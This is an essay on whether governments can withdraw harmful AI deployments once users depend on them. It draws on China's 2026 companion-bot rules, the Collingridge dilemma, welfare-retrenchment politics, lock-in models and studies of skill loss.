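# Whether governments can reverse a harmful AI deployment once people depend on it

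## What it means to reverse an AI deployment, and who depends on one

China's first rules on AI companions, chatbots that play a romantic partner or a dead relative, took effect on 15 July 2026. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut theirs down to comply. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes the many complaints that followed.

The services closed anyway, but it is much less clear that a government could close an AI system that banks, hospitals or its own ministries ran on. AI has spread quickly through homes, offices and public administration, and some of it will probably do harm that nobody anticipated at launch. By the time the harm is clear, the people who find a system useful will have reasons to keep it, and some of them will have the means to fight for it. Whether governments can still withdraw the system depends partly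 on engineering and partly, perhaps mostly, on politics.

### The forms a reversal can take

A reversal is a government act that ends, suspends, narrows or replaces a deployment already in use. Blocking a launch does not count, because nobody depends on the system yet. A company's decision to retire a model for commercial reasons does not count either, because no politician is accountable for it.

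The most drastic form of reversal is permanent withdrawal, which ends the service and its lawful use. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, copies remain after the order, so withdrawal stops little more than the official supply. A temporary suspension stops the service until a set date or until the supplier meets some condition. Suspension is easier to order because nobody has to concede that the service is gone for good. But if it lasts too long, people switch to something else, and the suspension in effect becomes a withdrawal.

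A restriction leaves the system running but bars some users or some uses. One example is China's ban on AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026). Restrictions have a political advantage over the other forms because they split the users, and those who keep access have little reason to fight for those who lose it. A government also faces less political pressure when those who lose access are too young to vote.

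Replacement means switching to another supplier while the task continues, as when a ministry orders its offices to stop using one company's model and use a rival's. The staff lose some weeks to the switch and have to learn a less familiar model, and the old supplier loses the customer.

Users can lose a service entirely even when the law only restricts it. The Chinese rules apply to services offering "sustained emotional interaction" and exempt customer service, work assistance, education and research, according to *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. For adults, they mostly require reminders, limits on excessive use and help in a crisis. But the big platforms removed their companion features altogether, so even adults who had followed every rule lost access.

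### Four kinds of dependent constituency

A dependent constituency consists of people or organisations that would lose something they rely on if a deployment ended, and that can act politically to keep it. A patient whose scan reaches a doctor sooner because of an AI sorting tool meets the first condition. If she has never heard of the tool, she does not meet the second, because she cannot campaign to keep something she doesn't know about.

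Consumers are the largest group of people who depend on AI deployments. In a reversal, they lose the service and the conversation history, saved work and habits they have built up in it. The ways they can respond are mostly public and take little effort. Chinese users of AI companions uninstalled apps in protest, urged one another to telephone the authorities, and tried to revive their partners by loading old chats into other apps. In a democracy, consumers can also vote on the issue, though few people will base their vote on an app.

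Firms that build products on another company's model also depend on it. OpenAI said in 2026 that its models reached more than two million businesses, CTV News reported. If a government withdraws the model, a firm's product may stop working or work worse, and the firm must rebuild and retest it on another model while its customers wait. To resist the withdrawal, the firm can sue, lobby through a trade association, ask for an exemption or a long deadline, and point to the jobs it supports. But a firm that can switch to a rival model in an afternoon has little reason to spend money defending the old one, so it is a weaker ally for the supplier than the customer count suggests.

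Public agencies belong to the government that would order the reversal. An agency that uses AI to sort claims or answer letters would lose capacity, and far more if it had already let go of the staff who used to do the work by hand. Its officials can resist quietly by asking for a waiver, complying slowly, or warning the minister about the backlog that would build up before the next election. They may also hold the only good figures on how well the system works, and therefore on whether it does harm.

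Suppliers, with their investors and workers, have the most money at stake. *Why OpenAI's DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* (Palazzolo, September 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to raise $30 billion in a round that could value it at around $1.4 trillion. According to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman Sachs puts global AI-related capital spending for 2026 above $1 trillion and estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the general trend in building work. Suppliers can hire lawyers and lobbyists, fund campaigns, threaten to invest elsewhere, or release a slightly different product that a government's order does not cover.

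Data-centre builders have less at stake than it may seem, partly because, as Lichtenberg points out, their work ends when the building is done. A data centre can also run any model its owner chooses, so its builders lose almost nothing when a regulator bans one companion app. They would lose a good deal from a measure broad enough to cut overall demand for computing. A government that targets one product at a time therefore threatens far fewer suppliers than one that attempts a broader reversal.

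### Use and dependence

People usually cite usage figures when they say that the world now depends on AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products. That count treats a person who asked for a pancake recipe the same as a programmer who worked with the system all week. Whether someone pays is a crude way to separate light users from heavy ones. When OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, it had a little over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one in eighteen.

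The US Census Bureau's survey found that 25.0% of establishments used AI in some business function, and another 28.2% expected to within six months, according to figures Lichtenberg reported in December 2026. The survey counts workplaces, so a shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a warehouse whose ordering runs on one. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, while growth has slowed in establishments with fewer than ten people. The Bureau widened its question in November 2025, so figures from before and after that date can't be read as a single trend.

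Surveys of workers give higher numbers, partly because they count occasional use. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, a report for the polling company Gallup, found that half of employed US adults in February 2026 said they used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year. Only 28% used it at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily. In the same survey, 41% said their organisation had brought in AI tools, so some workers evidently use AI that their employer did not introduce.

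Time is the closest thing to a measure of reliance. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults in a national tracker used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. It accounted for only 6.3% of total work hours, and the time it saved came to 2.2% of those hours. On a forty-hour week, that saving is a little over fifty minutes per worker, or about two hours per user. Losing it would be noticeable but hardly crippling. For some people, the loss would surely be much worse than the average. The figure also covers only individual use, so it leaves out AI that runs inside a firm's own systems without anyone opening a chat window.

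Dependence is about what happens on removal. For any one user it comes to the value of the system, minus the value of the best substitute, plus the cost of moving over:

$$L = V_{\text{system}} - V_{\text{substitute}} + C_{\text{switching}}$$

A substitute here is another product or practice that gives users most of what the withdrawn one gave. How often people use a system can be a poor guide to *L*. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but could switch to a nearly identical rival has a large first term and a small *L*. A benefits office that uses its system only once a month, to recalculate every payment, may have a very large *L* if nobody there remembers how to do the calculation.

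The same formula explains why the scope of an order matters. A ban on one chatbot leaves the others available, so the second term stays high, but after a ban on the whole category the best substitute may be a search engine, a colleague or nothing. That fallback is tolerable for many office tasks, because people searched and wrote without AI before. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup AI had cut the time they spent searching and writing, while most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort. Substitutes can also fail for reasons that a list of features wouldn't show. ByteDance steered users of its companion towards another of its apps, which builds AI characters, and one user told a reporter that it was just not the same.

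### The Collingridge dilemma and the window for correction

Acting early makes sense if dependence grows with time, but it is difficult for a reason David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to control, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

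Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that it does or will do harm and can still change it. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, when its design and use could still be altered, nobody could have foreseen the smog or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now the trouble is obvious, but towns, jobs and other technologies have developed around the car, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment.

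He also listed features that make a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. The data centres behind AI have all of these features, but an operator can change a chatbot, or turn it off, within a day.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. He did not think better forecasting would help. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it early on, when the harms are unknown. Nobody planning for the car in 1908, for example, could have budgeted for air-quality monitoring. This objection is reasonable, but Croy makes a stronger one against the dilemma itself, which is that knowledge comes by degrees. The electric car was new in 1990, yet its consequences were far easier to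 forecast than those of the car in 1908, because so much was already known about cars. Knowledge can also come from other countries. Chinese regulators, for example, could look at American cases in which young people killed themselves after talking to AI companions.

There may be a window for correction, a period when the harm is known well enough to justify reversal and dependence is still low enough to permit it. If knowledge of the harm and dependence both rise over time, the window opens at $t_k$, when knowledge reaches the level of proof that a government needs. It closes at $t_d$, when dependence is so high that the government will not accept the consequences of reversal. If $t_k$ comes before $t_d$, the government can act in the time between them; otherwise there is no window, and Collingridge's dilemma holds in full.

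Both thresholds can shift. A regulator needs less proof to suspend a system for a month than to withdraw it permanently, and users will tolerate a suspension more readily, so the window for suspension opens earlier and closes later than the window for withdrawal. A better substitute delays $t_d$. Dependence can also fall if users come to dislike a system or switch to a rival, and a closed window may then reopen.

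The first threshold is the less clear of the two, because people dispute what counts as harm when a government has to decide. Xinhua defended the Chinese rules by citing a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and did not want to talk to real people. Zhang (2026) argued in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that policymakers were addressing the problem superficially and should support people who seek comfort. Some users suspected that policymakers were really worried about the birth rate.

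Expert opinion does not always settle whether a deployment is harmful. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s the leading scientific authority on environmental lead produced findings that established a mistaken limit for safe exposure. They also cite Collingridge's observation that better-funded interests get more of the expertise and that secrecy rules shield key facts from criticism. With AI, the supplier often holds the usage records, which makes scrutiny harder still. Governments can also withdraw a harmless system by mistake, depriving people of something useful without preventing any harm. This mistake is easier to make when a deployment is easy to reverse.

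### Three views of whether governments can act

The first view comes from research on retrenchment, the cutting or ending of a benefit that people already receive. It holds that beneficiaries notice their loss and punish the politicians responsible, so withdrawal becomes too politically risky to attempt once users organise, even where it is technically simple. The second view is that staff, skills and surrounding systems adapt to a technology until leaving it is harder than keeping it, a state known as lock-in. A government that wants to withdraw then has no working alternative to go back to. The third view is that governments can undo entrenched arrangements, because they can compensate the losers, substitutes improve, and some arrangements undermine their own support. If so, a government that misses one chance to reverse a deployment may get another.

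## The view that beneficiaries make withdrawal too costly for politicians

Most of the evidence that beneficiaries can block a withdrawal comes from two governments' attempts to cut social programmes in the 1980s. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both wanted a smaller welfare state, and both seemed well placed to get one. Unions were losing members, the opposition parties were weak, and Thatcher had a solid majority in a parliament that could pass almost anything her cabinet proposed. The political scientist Paul Pierson examined both records programme by programme in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) and concluded that most of the welfare state had survived.

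His explanation is that cutting a programme is a different political task from creating one. A government can take credit for creating a pension, but cutting it takes money from people who have planned around it and who by then have associations, lobbyists and allies among the officials who pay them. Unions and left-wing parties had helped to build many of these programmes, but weak unions did not lead to deep cuts because the programmes had acquired supporters of their own.

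### What Reagan and Thatcher managed to cut

Social spending barely changed as a share of GDP. In Britain it was 24.1% in 1978 and 23.0% in 1990, and US federal social spending went from 11.2% to 11.3%. Pierson did not want to rely on these totals, because unemployment pushes spending up even when each claimant gets less, and because some cuts take decades to have their full effect. So he judged how far each set of reforms would reduce benefits in the long run or move provision to the private sector. His ratings are for the success of the cutting, so "low" means that the programme largely survived.

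| Programme | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions | High | Low |
| Housing | High | High |
| Income support | Low | Low |
| Health care | Low | Low to moderate |
| Disability and sickness | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |

Only three of the ten ratings are high. In those cases the governments hid the losses, divided the losers or compensated some of them. The British pension scheme that Thatcher cut was also young, as Parliament had created it only in 1975. *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (Pierson, 1996) contrasts it with the mature schemes of Germany, Sweden and the United States, which governments could do little more than trim.

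Thatcher's ministers considered replacing the National Health Service, which treats patients at little or no charge, with compulsory private insurance. They dropped the idea in 1982 and again in 1988, and Thatcher promised that the service was "safe with us". One reason was voters' attachment to the service. Another was that private insurance was a poor substitute, with premiums rising 61% between 1981 and 1983 while retail prices rose 14%. It is hard to say how much of the service's survival was due to its beneficiaries and how much to the lack of a better alternative.

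The American disability case is a clearer example, and it is closer to what a regulator does when it suspends a product. In 1980 Congress told the Social Security Administration to check whether people on disability insurance still qualified, and it expected to save about $10 million over four years. The Reagan administration started early and reviewed far more people than planned. It ended benefits for nearly half of the people it reviewed, close to 500,000 by 1984, and more than 200,000 of them won their benefits back on appeal. Reporters found cases of severe hardship, including suicides. Twenty-eight states stopped carrying out the reviews, some of them under court order. Congress then voted to restrain the administration, by 410 to 1 in the House and 96 to 0 in the Senate, where Reagan's party had the majority.

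Elsewhere in the book, Pierson uses disability claimants as an example of people who are hard to organise, since they live scattered across the country and have few links with one another. They still won, because judges faced courts full of appeals, governors feared that people struck off the rolls would turn to state assistance, and legislators heard from angry constituents. People who depend on a programme can evidently defend it without a strong organisation of their own if their losses are visible and cause problems for people in power.

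Sweden is a harder test because its government could point to a real emergency. Unemployment rose from 3% in 1989 to over 12% in 1993, and the budget went from the largest surplus among the rich democracies to the largest deficit. A centre-right coalition cut unemployment benefit from 90% to 80% of earnings and made people wait longer for it, but did not change the structure of the welfare state. It lost the 1994 election to Social Democrats who promised to close the deficit mainly by raising taxes. Pierson found a similar pattern in opinion polls across countries, with support for social spending slipping when the economy did badly, then recovering at the first sign of serious cuts. If people react to AI in the same way, a poll taken before a ban will understate the opposition to it.

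### Why the few can outweigh the many

Suppose a government bans an AI product. The ban costs each of the product's 1 million users $500 and saves each of 100 million other people $10, say by ending a kind of fraud that the product made easy. The users lose $500 million in total and the others gain $1 billion, but each user has 50 times as much at stake as each person who benefits.

The economist Mancur Olson explained why this matters in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), on which Pierson draws. People enjoy a political victory whether or not they helped to win it, so most of them leave the work to others. A purely self-interested person will take part only if

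$$p \times s > c$$

where *s* is her stake, *c* is what taking part costs her, and *p* is how much her own effort raises the chance of winning. Say that writing to a legislator takes $20 worth of her time. A user with $500 at stake will write if she thinks that her letter raises the chance of saving the product by more than four percentage points. A person with $10 at stake would not write even if she were certain that her letter would decide the matter.

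One letter raises the chance of success by far less than four percentage points, so concentrated benefits alone don't lead users to organise. Olson argued that groups attract members by offering something that only members get. The American Association of Retired Persons sold health insurance to its members, and by the late 1980s it had 28 million of them and a staff of 1,300. The supplier of an AI product doesn't need this kind of incentive. If it stands to lose $50 million, a $1 million lobbying campaign pays for itself if it raises the chance of winning by two percentage points, and the supplier has no one else to leave the lobbying to.

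Voters also react more strongly to losses than to gains, which makes withdrawal even harder for politicians. Pierson cites experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people took bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Studies of American elections found that disliking a candidate had a stronger effect than liking one on whether people voted or deserted their usual party. If voters weigh a lost dollar as heavily as two gained dollars, the users' $500 million loss matters as much to them as a $1 billion gain, so a ban worth twice what it costs only breaks even with voters.

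The winners from a ban outnumber the losers by a hundred to one, which should help the government in an election. If one user in ten votes against the government over the ban, it loses 100,000 votes, which it can recover if one winner in a thousand votes for it out of gratitude. The argument assumes that even this is unlikely, because hardly anyone notices a fraud that did not happen to them. That is plausible when the harm is $10 each for 100 million people, but less so if the harm was frightening and widely reported.

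Institutions are also said to make withdrawal harder, because a measure that needs approval at many stages gives its opponents many chances to stop it, which political scientists call veto points. Béland, Campbell and Weaver's *Policy Feedback* (2022) recounts Ellen Immergut's comparison of health reform in Switzerland, France and Sweden. Swiss doctors blocked reforms more successfully than French or Swedish doctors because federalism and referendums gave them more opportunities to oppose them.

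This is probably the weakest part of the argument. Pierson points out that a system with few veto points concentrates blame along with power. Thatcher could pass nearly anything, but everyone knew whom to punish for it. She made local councils raise money through an unpopular poll tax, but voters still blamed her, which helped end her career. American officials face more obstacles, but they can more easily say that somebody else made the decision. So it isn't obvious that an AI ban would be harder to pass in Washington than in London, though the fight would be more public.

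### Blame avoidance

Politicians who understand this will try to avoid imposing the loss themselves. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, R. Kent Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular acts than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. The strategies he described include keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, leaving the decision to someone else, and switching to the popular side. Politicians also give up discretion, even where keeping it would have let them claim credit.

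Three of these could be used when a ministry's AI system wrongly rejects some benefit claims. The minister can limit the agenda by never ordering an audit, so that she doesn't face a published error rate and have to choose between the people wronged and the people who like their claims settled quickly. The legislature can pass the buck by giving a regulator the power to suspend AI systems and sending complaints there. Or it can surrender discretion by passing a law that suspends any system whose error rate goes above 2%. Nobody then has to order the suspension, just as index-linked benefits rise or fall each year without a vote.

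Only the missing audit protects the AI system. A regulator with its own powers, or an automatic rule, would make a suspension more likely, because either would take the decision away from people who have to win elections. Under blame avoidance, politicians look for the option that will get them into the least trouble. That option isn't always to keep a harmful system in use, because a system that has visibly hurt people can cause a lot of trouble. For example, a minister who leaves a chatbot running after several users have died will have to answer to their parents.

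Weaver's theory supports the conclusion that withdrawal is too damaging for politicians only if voters blame a government more for taking a product away than for leaving it in place. They often do. When an app stops working on the day a minister bans it, the cause is obvious. When an app does harm, a government that did nothing shares the responsibility with the supplier, the user and the user's family.

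Party competition probably also helps keep a harmful AI system in use. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, argues that politicians are drawn to negative messages because people pay more attention to them, and that a politics full of such messages tends to end in stalemate. An opposition party can attack the government either for banning a product people depend on or for letting the harm continue. If both sides expect these attacks and do nothing, the product stays on the market.

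The strength of these motives is less clear. The research note *On credit and blame* observes that analysts often invoke the two ideas but do not understand them well. The theory can predict that a minister will hesitate to impose a ban, but not how many angry users it would take to stop her.

### How a policy changes later politics

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later politics. In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), Pierson distinguished two kinds. Resource effects change people's money, organisations and reasons to act. Interpretive effects change what people know and believe, including what they think they are owed and whom they hold responsible.

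American pensions for Civil War veterans produced feedback that both built and eroded support for them. Béland and colleagues retell Theda Skocpol's account, in which more generous pensions drew veterans into an association called the Grand Army of the Republic. The association then set up a committee in Washington to lobby on pensions. This resource effect strengthened the programme. But party politicians had also used the pensions as patronage, and this link to patronage weakened support for the programme and for a wider system of old-age pensions.

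Officials can be the first to defend a policy, before the public has much to lose. The administrators of US Social Security protected the scheme during the Second World War, when it was a few years old and still lacked a strong constituency of beneficiaries. Later they lobbied Congress and successive presidents to expand it. An agency's AI unit could defend an AI system in the same way. Its staff would know the system best, their jobs would depend on it, and they would advise ministers on whether it could be switched off.

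The money customers pay an AI supplier is a resource effect, because the supplier can spend some of it on lobbyists. The experience hospital staff build up with a system is also a resource effect, and they would lose it if they had to switch to another. These effects can grow into lock-in.

The interpretive effects of AI come from what users see. A person who uses a chatbot every day sees how it helps her but not any harm that falls on somebody else. Even the person harmed may not recognise the harm, as when a loan applicant is turned down because of an automated score and never learns why. People also get used to a service, and once they expect an immediate answer from a public office at midnight, going back to office hours feels like a cut, even though nobody promised them the night service.

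### Barnett's version for advanced AI

Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, applies some of this thinking to AI directly. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, and he asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide that they must. He lists fifteen developments that could cost them this ability, and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. Ten of the fifteen are mainly technical. The other five are political:

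| Political development | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|
| Societal dependence and public support | Difficult |
| AI company influence | Reversible |
| States refuse international verification | Reversible |
| Lack of deterrence and enforcement | Reversible |
| Geopolitical changes | Difficult |

Barnett's reasons for worrying about dependence are close to Pierson's. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the immediate losses from restraint become larger and easier to see, even if the risks of continuing are larger still. Investors build data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. The public may come to support further development because of medical advances or fondness for their AI companions, though Barnett allows that job losses and misuse could turn them against it.

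Barnett's ratings are judgements that he does not test against past cases. He marks dependence and company influence as making each other worse, yet of the two he rates only dependence as difficult to reverse. If companies have influence partly because so many people rely on them, the influence should last about as long as the reliance does. Influence may still be easier to reverse, because limits on lobbying and campaign spending could remove part of it while people go on using the products. However, a government would have to pass those limits despite opposition from the same companies.

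A more important limit is that Barnett writes about restraining development, not withdrawing a system already in use. Under the plan he considers, governments would ban training runs above a certain size and let existing models keep running. He thinks today's models are not catastrophically dangerous, so they don't need to be turned off, and that leaving them on would reduce the material losses and political difficulty of restraint. A user would keep the chatbot she has and miss out on a better one she has never tried. In Kahneman and Tversky's terms, that is a forgone gain, which people resent much less than a loss.

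The plan is sensible politics, but it doesn't help a government deal with a system that people already use. Barnett's ratings don't transfer directly to a single withdrawal. The "difficult" rating may be too optimistic in that case, because voters would lose something they have. But all the large AI companies would oppose a halt to all frontier development, whereas an order against one harmful product may please the supplier's rivals.

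### From benefits to AI products

Pierson studied legal entitlements that the state pays for. Private companies provide most AI products, and users have no right to them beyond their current subscription. This difference affects some steps of the argument much more than others.

The availability of substitutes most weakens the claim that losses are concentrated. A person who loses a chatbot can usually find another, whereas a pensioner who loses her state pension can't sign up for one from a different state. In the earlier example, each user lost $500, fifty times what each person who benefited from the ban gained. If a rival product gives users $480 of the same value and switching is free, each loses only $20, or twice what each person who benefits gains. Their total loss falls from $500 million to $20 million. A ban on every product of that kind would restore the original numbers.

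Substitutes also affect how long the anger lasts. The people the Reagan administration cut off had nothing else to turn to, so they were still fighting when Congress took up their cause. Chatbot users who find a tolerable replacement in the first month may have lost interest by the time a legislature votes.

Voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, whether they lose a government benefit or a commercial product, because the reaction does not depend on who provided the thing lost. But the reaction is probably stronger when they lose an entitlement. People who have paid into a pension for thirty years think of it as theirs, while subscribers to an AI service are used to the company changing or retiring models without asking them. A government may also be able to leave some of the blame with the supplier by ordering it to fix a fault and letting it decide whether the product is worth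 fixing.

A constituency can form around privately provided benefits. Béland and colleagues discuss Jacob Hacker's work on American health insurance and pensions, much of which employers provide under state regulation. These private benefits shaped what people expected and how they mobilised in much the same way as public ones, and constrained later reforms. But employers' insurance had decades to have these effects, and it paid for things people could not easily buy on their own. AI users have no equivalent of the retired persons' association, and an individual user has little reason to found one.

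Other groups may defend a product on its users' behalf. The beneficiaries of Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, have little political influence, but the programme lasted partly because state governors wanted the federal money. In Pierson's account, health-care providers and employers also supported expanding it, because they feared that a growing number of uninsured workers would lead to more drastic reform. An AI product with a million indifferent users may be safe from withdrawal if one large supplier and a few government departments want to keep it. Organised beneficiaries can therefore still deter politicians from withdrawing a product, but suppliers, business customers and agencies are likely to do the organising.

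Governments usually need a new law to cut an entitlement, so veto points protect the beneficiaries. But a regulator can often suspend a product under existing powers, and the users' allies then need a majority or a favourable judge to reverse the decision. The Reagan administration also had existing powers to use when it tried to cut disability insurance, and it still lost, so this advantage isn't decisive. However, disability claimants had a legal right to the benefit and could each appeal. A chatbot user normally has no such right, so the main court challenge would come from the supplier.

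Reagan and Thatcher also had different aims from a government that withdraws an AI system because it causes harm. They wanted to save money and reduce the role of the state, and few people could say that somebody else's pension had harmed them. But the harm from an AI system may be as concentrated as the benefit. A thousand families with a serious grievance are also a constituency, and Olson's inequality applies to them as much as to the users.

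An AI product's age is a poor guide to how entrenched it is. The British pension scheme was easy to cut while it was young because few people had built up much of a claim on it. But an AI product is useful from the first day, so its users can have something to lose within weeks. They have much more to lose once they have given up whatever they used before.

Pierson's argument applies almost fully where an AI system delivers an entitlement. Suppose a court finds that the AI system discriminates in the benefits office where nobody remembers how to calculate the payments. Switching it off would stop payments to people who may never have heard of it. They would have no other supplier, and they would know which government was responsible.

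## The view that technical dependence removes the option

The minister responsible for that benefits office may have a majority, a clear law and a court ruling behind her, but she still can't switch the system off on Friday if nobody can work out Monday's payments without it. On this view, a government can have the political and legal backing to withdraw a system and still find that withdrawal would do more damage than the system does, or that nobody can carry it out.

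Preparation can reduce the damage, but whether anyone can carry out the order depends mostly on who holds copies of the model.

### Why users stay with a worse system

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a population can get stuck with the worse of two technologies even though each person chooses sensibly. He set out the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published the best-known version in 1989. In the model, people arrive in random order, pick whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Some prefer one and some the other, but each technology gains value as more people adopt it, partly because experience leads to better versions. If chance gives one a big enough lead, every newcomer from then on chooses it, even those who would have preferred the other.

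The value of a technology to a user is

$$V = a + r \times n$$

where *a* is what it would be worth to her if nobody else used it, *n* is the number of users, and *r* is what each additional user adds. Take a deployed AI system with an *a* of 8 and a safer rival with an *a* of 10. Both gain 0.5 for every million users, and the rival has none yet.

| Users of the deployed system | Value if everyone stays | Value to one user who switches alone | Value if everyone switches together |
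|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 million | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 million | 13 | 10 | 15 |

Once the worse system has more than 4 million users, someone choosing alone prefers it. At 10 million users, she would lose 3 by leaving alone, although everyone would gain 2 by leaving together. If a government offered each person a subsidy of 2 to switch, nobody would. Arthur gives the example of an island where drivers have all settled on one side of the road. Offering individual drivers a small payment to change sides would probably have no effect.

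But a government can order all the drivers to change sides at once, as Sweden did in 1967. It may not have to order every user to switch. Once 3 million of the 10 million users have switched, both systems are worth 11.5, and after that the rest gain by switching too. If public agencies and their contractors make up 3 million of the users, ordering them to switch might be enough.

So the model explains why users won't leave on their own, but not why a government couldn't make them. The example leaves out the things that make a forced move difficult. If each user loses 5 in retraining and the values are yearly, users need two and a half years to make up the loss. The safer system also has to exist and be able to take on 10 million users. Otherwise, people ordered to leave would drop from 13 to the value of whatever they did before.

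*r* also varies widely between AI products. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gains almost nothing from its other users. A hospital gains more, because new staff arrive already trained on a common system and other firms write software that connects to it.

### The dispute over QWERTY

Economists disagree about how often people get stuck with a worse technology. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David wrote about in 1985. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. In David's account, this kept out an arguably better layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936.

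*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The ergonomic studies it cited found Dvorak to be between 2.3% and 6.2% faster, which may not be enough to make relearning to type worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that markets often keep an inferior standard, since somebody usually stands to profit from replacing it.

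Arthur assumed that nobody owned the competing technologies or could set their prices strategically. AI companies own their models and can set prices this way. In the example, a supplier of the safer system would have to pay the first switchers 3 each, then less as more users joined, and nothing once 3 million had switched. The payments would total 4.5 million, while users would gain 20 million a year, so a well-funded rival might get users to switch without government action.

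This is a good reply for keyboards, but it is much weaker where the harm falls on people who aren't users. A scoring system that wrongly turns down loan applicants may still suit the bank that uses it, in which case no rival can make money by selling the bank a system that fixes the errors. A government that wanted to remove the original system would still have to deal with everything the bank had built around it.

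### When nobody can do the work by hand

If no other AI system is safe enough, users need a fallback that doesn't rely on AI and that someone has kept ready and tested. The fallback is usually people, who lose skills they don't use.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, builds this problem into Arthur's formula. A user can check what an AI system produces or accept it by default. Accepting is quicker, so people who check fall behind and many of them give up, though everyone would be better off if all of them checked. Hila's version of the formula is

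$$U = \frac{P(n)}{C} + r \times n$$

where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and the last term is Arthur's gain from other users. Quality may rise at first. Past some critical number of users it falls, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. Hila gives no figure for this number and makes no prediction about what happens after a system is removed.

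In the earlier example, suppose errors reduce the deployed system's own worth from 8 to 6. With 10 million users, the system is still worth 11, against 10 for someone who switches alone, so nobody leaves. Its own worth would have to fall below 5 before anyone did. People who have stopped checking the system also stop noticing harm, so a government gets proof later, when users are more dependent. Skill loss could therefore shorten the time available for correction, both by delaying proof and by making users dependent sooner.

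Some field evidence suggests that skills fade quickly. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a 2025 study of nineteen experienced doctors who had AI assistance with colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel. After twelve weeks, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found a precancerous growth had fallen by 21%. This was a before-and-after comparison of a small group, so something else may have changed as well. Even so, the decline is notable because the doctors were experienced and twelve weeks is a short time.

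Another 2025 study cited by Park and colleagues found that students who had practised with GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower than other students in an exam taken without it. They were still learning the material, so they had probably failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such drop.

Older research on airline pilots found a more uneven loss of skill. Pilots who had relied on automation for years could still handle the controls well, but 38% failed basic tests of whether they understood the aircraft's situation. A fallback could decay in the same way if staff remember how to fill in every form but forget how to spot a claim that looks wrong.

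None of these studies measured how long people took to recover their skills after losing the tool for good. The only estimates of recovery time come from models.

### How slow would recovery be?

The model that Park and colleagues built follows two quantities. One is *H*, human skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other is *D*, the share of the work that people hand to AI. Skill changes according to

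$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H + \varepsilon)(1 - H)(1 - D) - \beta H D$$

The first part of the equation describes learning, which requires practice and so stops when people delegate everything. People who already have some skill learn faster. The small number *ε*, set at 0.01, allows people to relearn from nothing. The second part describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In a companion equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate.

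In simulations by Park and colleagues, human skill stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's ability was below 0.80 of an expert's. Skill settled at 0.59 when the AI's ability was 0.85, and at 0.16 when it was 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85. They call this the enrichment paradox, because a better tool leaves people less capable. Each loss of skill gives people another reason to delegate, which causes more loss.

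Park and colleagues describe the 0.85 threshold as a hypothesis, and there are good reasons not to take the number literally. They estimate from exam and coding benchmarks that GPT-4 had already passed it in March 2023. If those benchmarks measured ability at work, many professions would have been past the threshold for more than three years. Yet Americans still spent only a small share of their working hours using generative AI in 2026, far short of full delegation. Park and colleagues also set the forgetting rate for each profession from a single observation, so those fits can't distinguish a sudden collapse from a gradual decline. Their larger test compares school mathematics scores with internet use from 2003 to 2022, almost entirely before chatbots.

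Other modellers expect a similar split. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), delegation helps at first, but users end up either highly skilled or persistently reliant, depending on their initial skill. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) also predicts a threshold. According to that paper, the prediction would be refuted if skill declined in a straight line as people delegated more.

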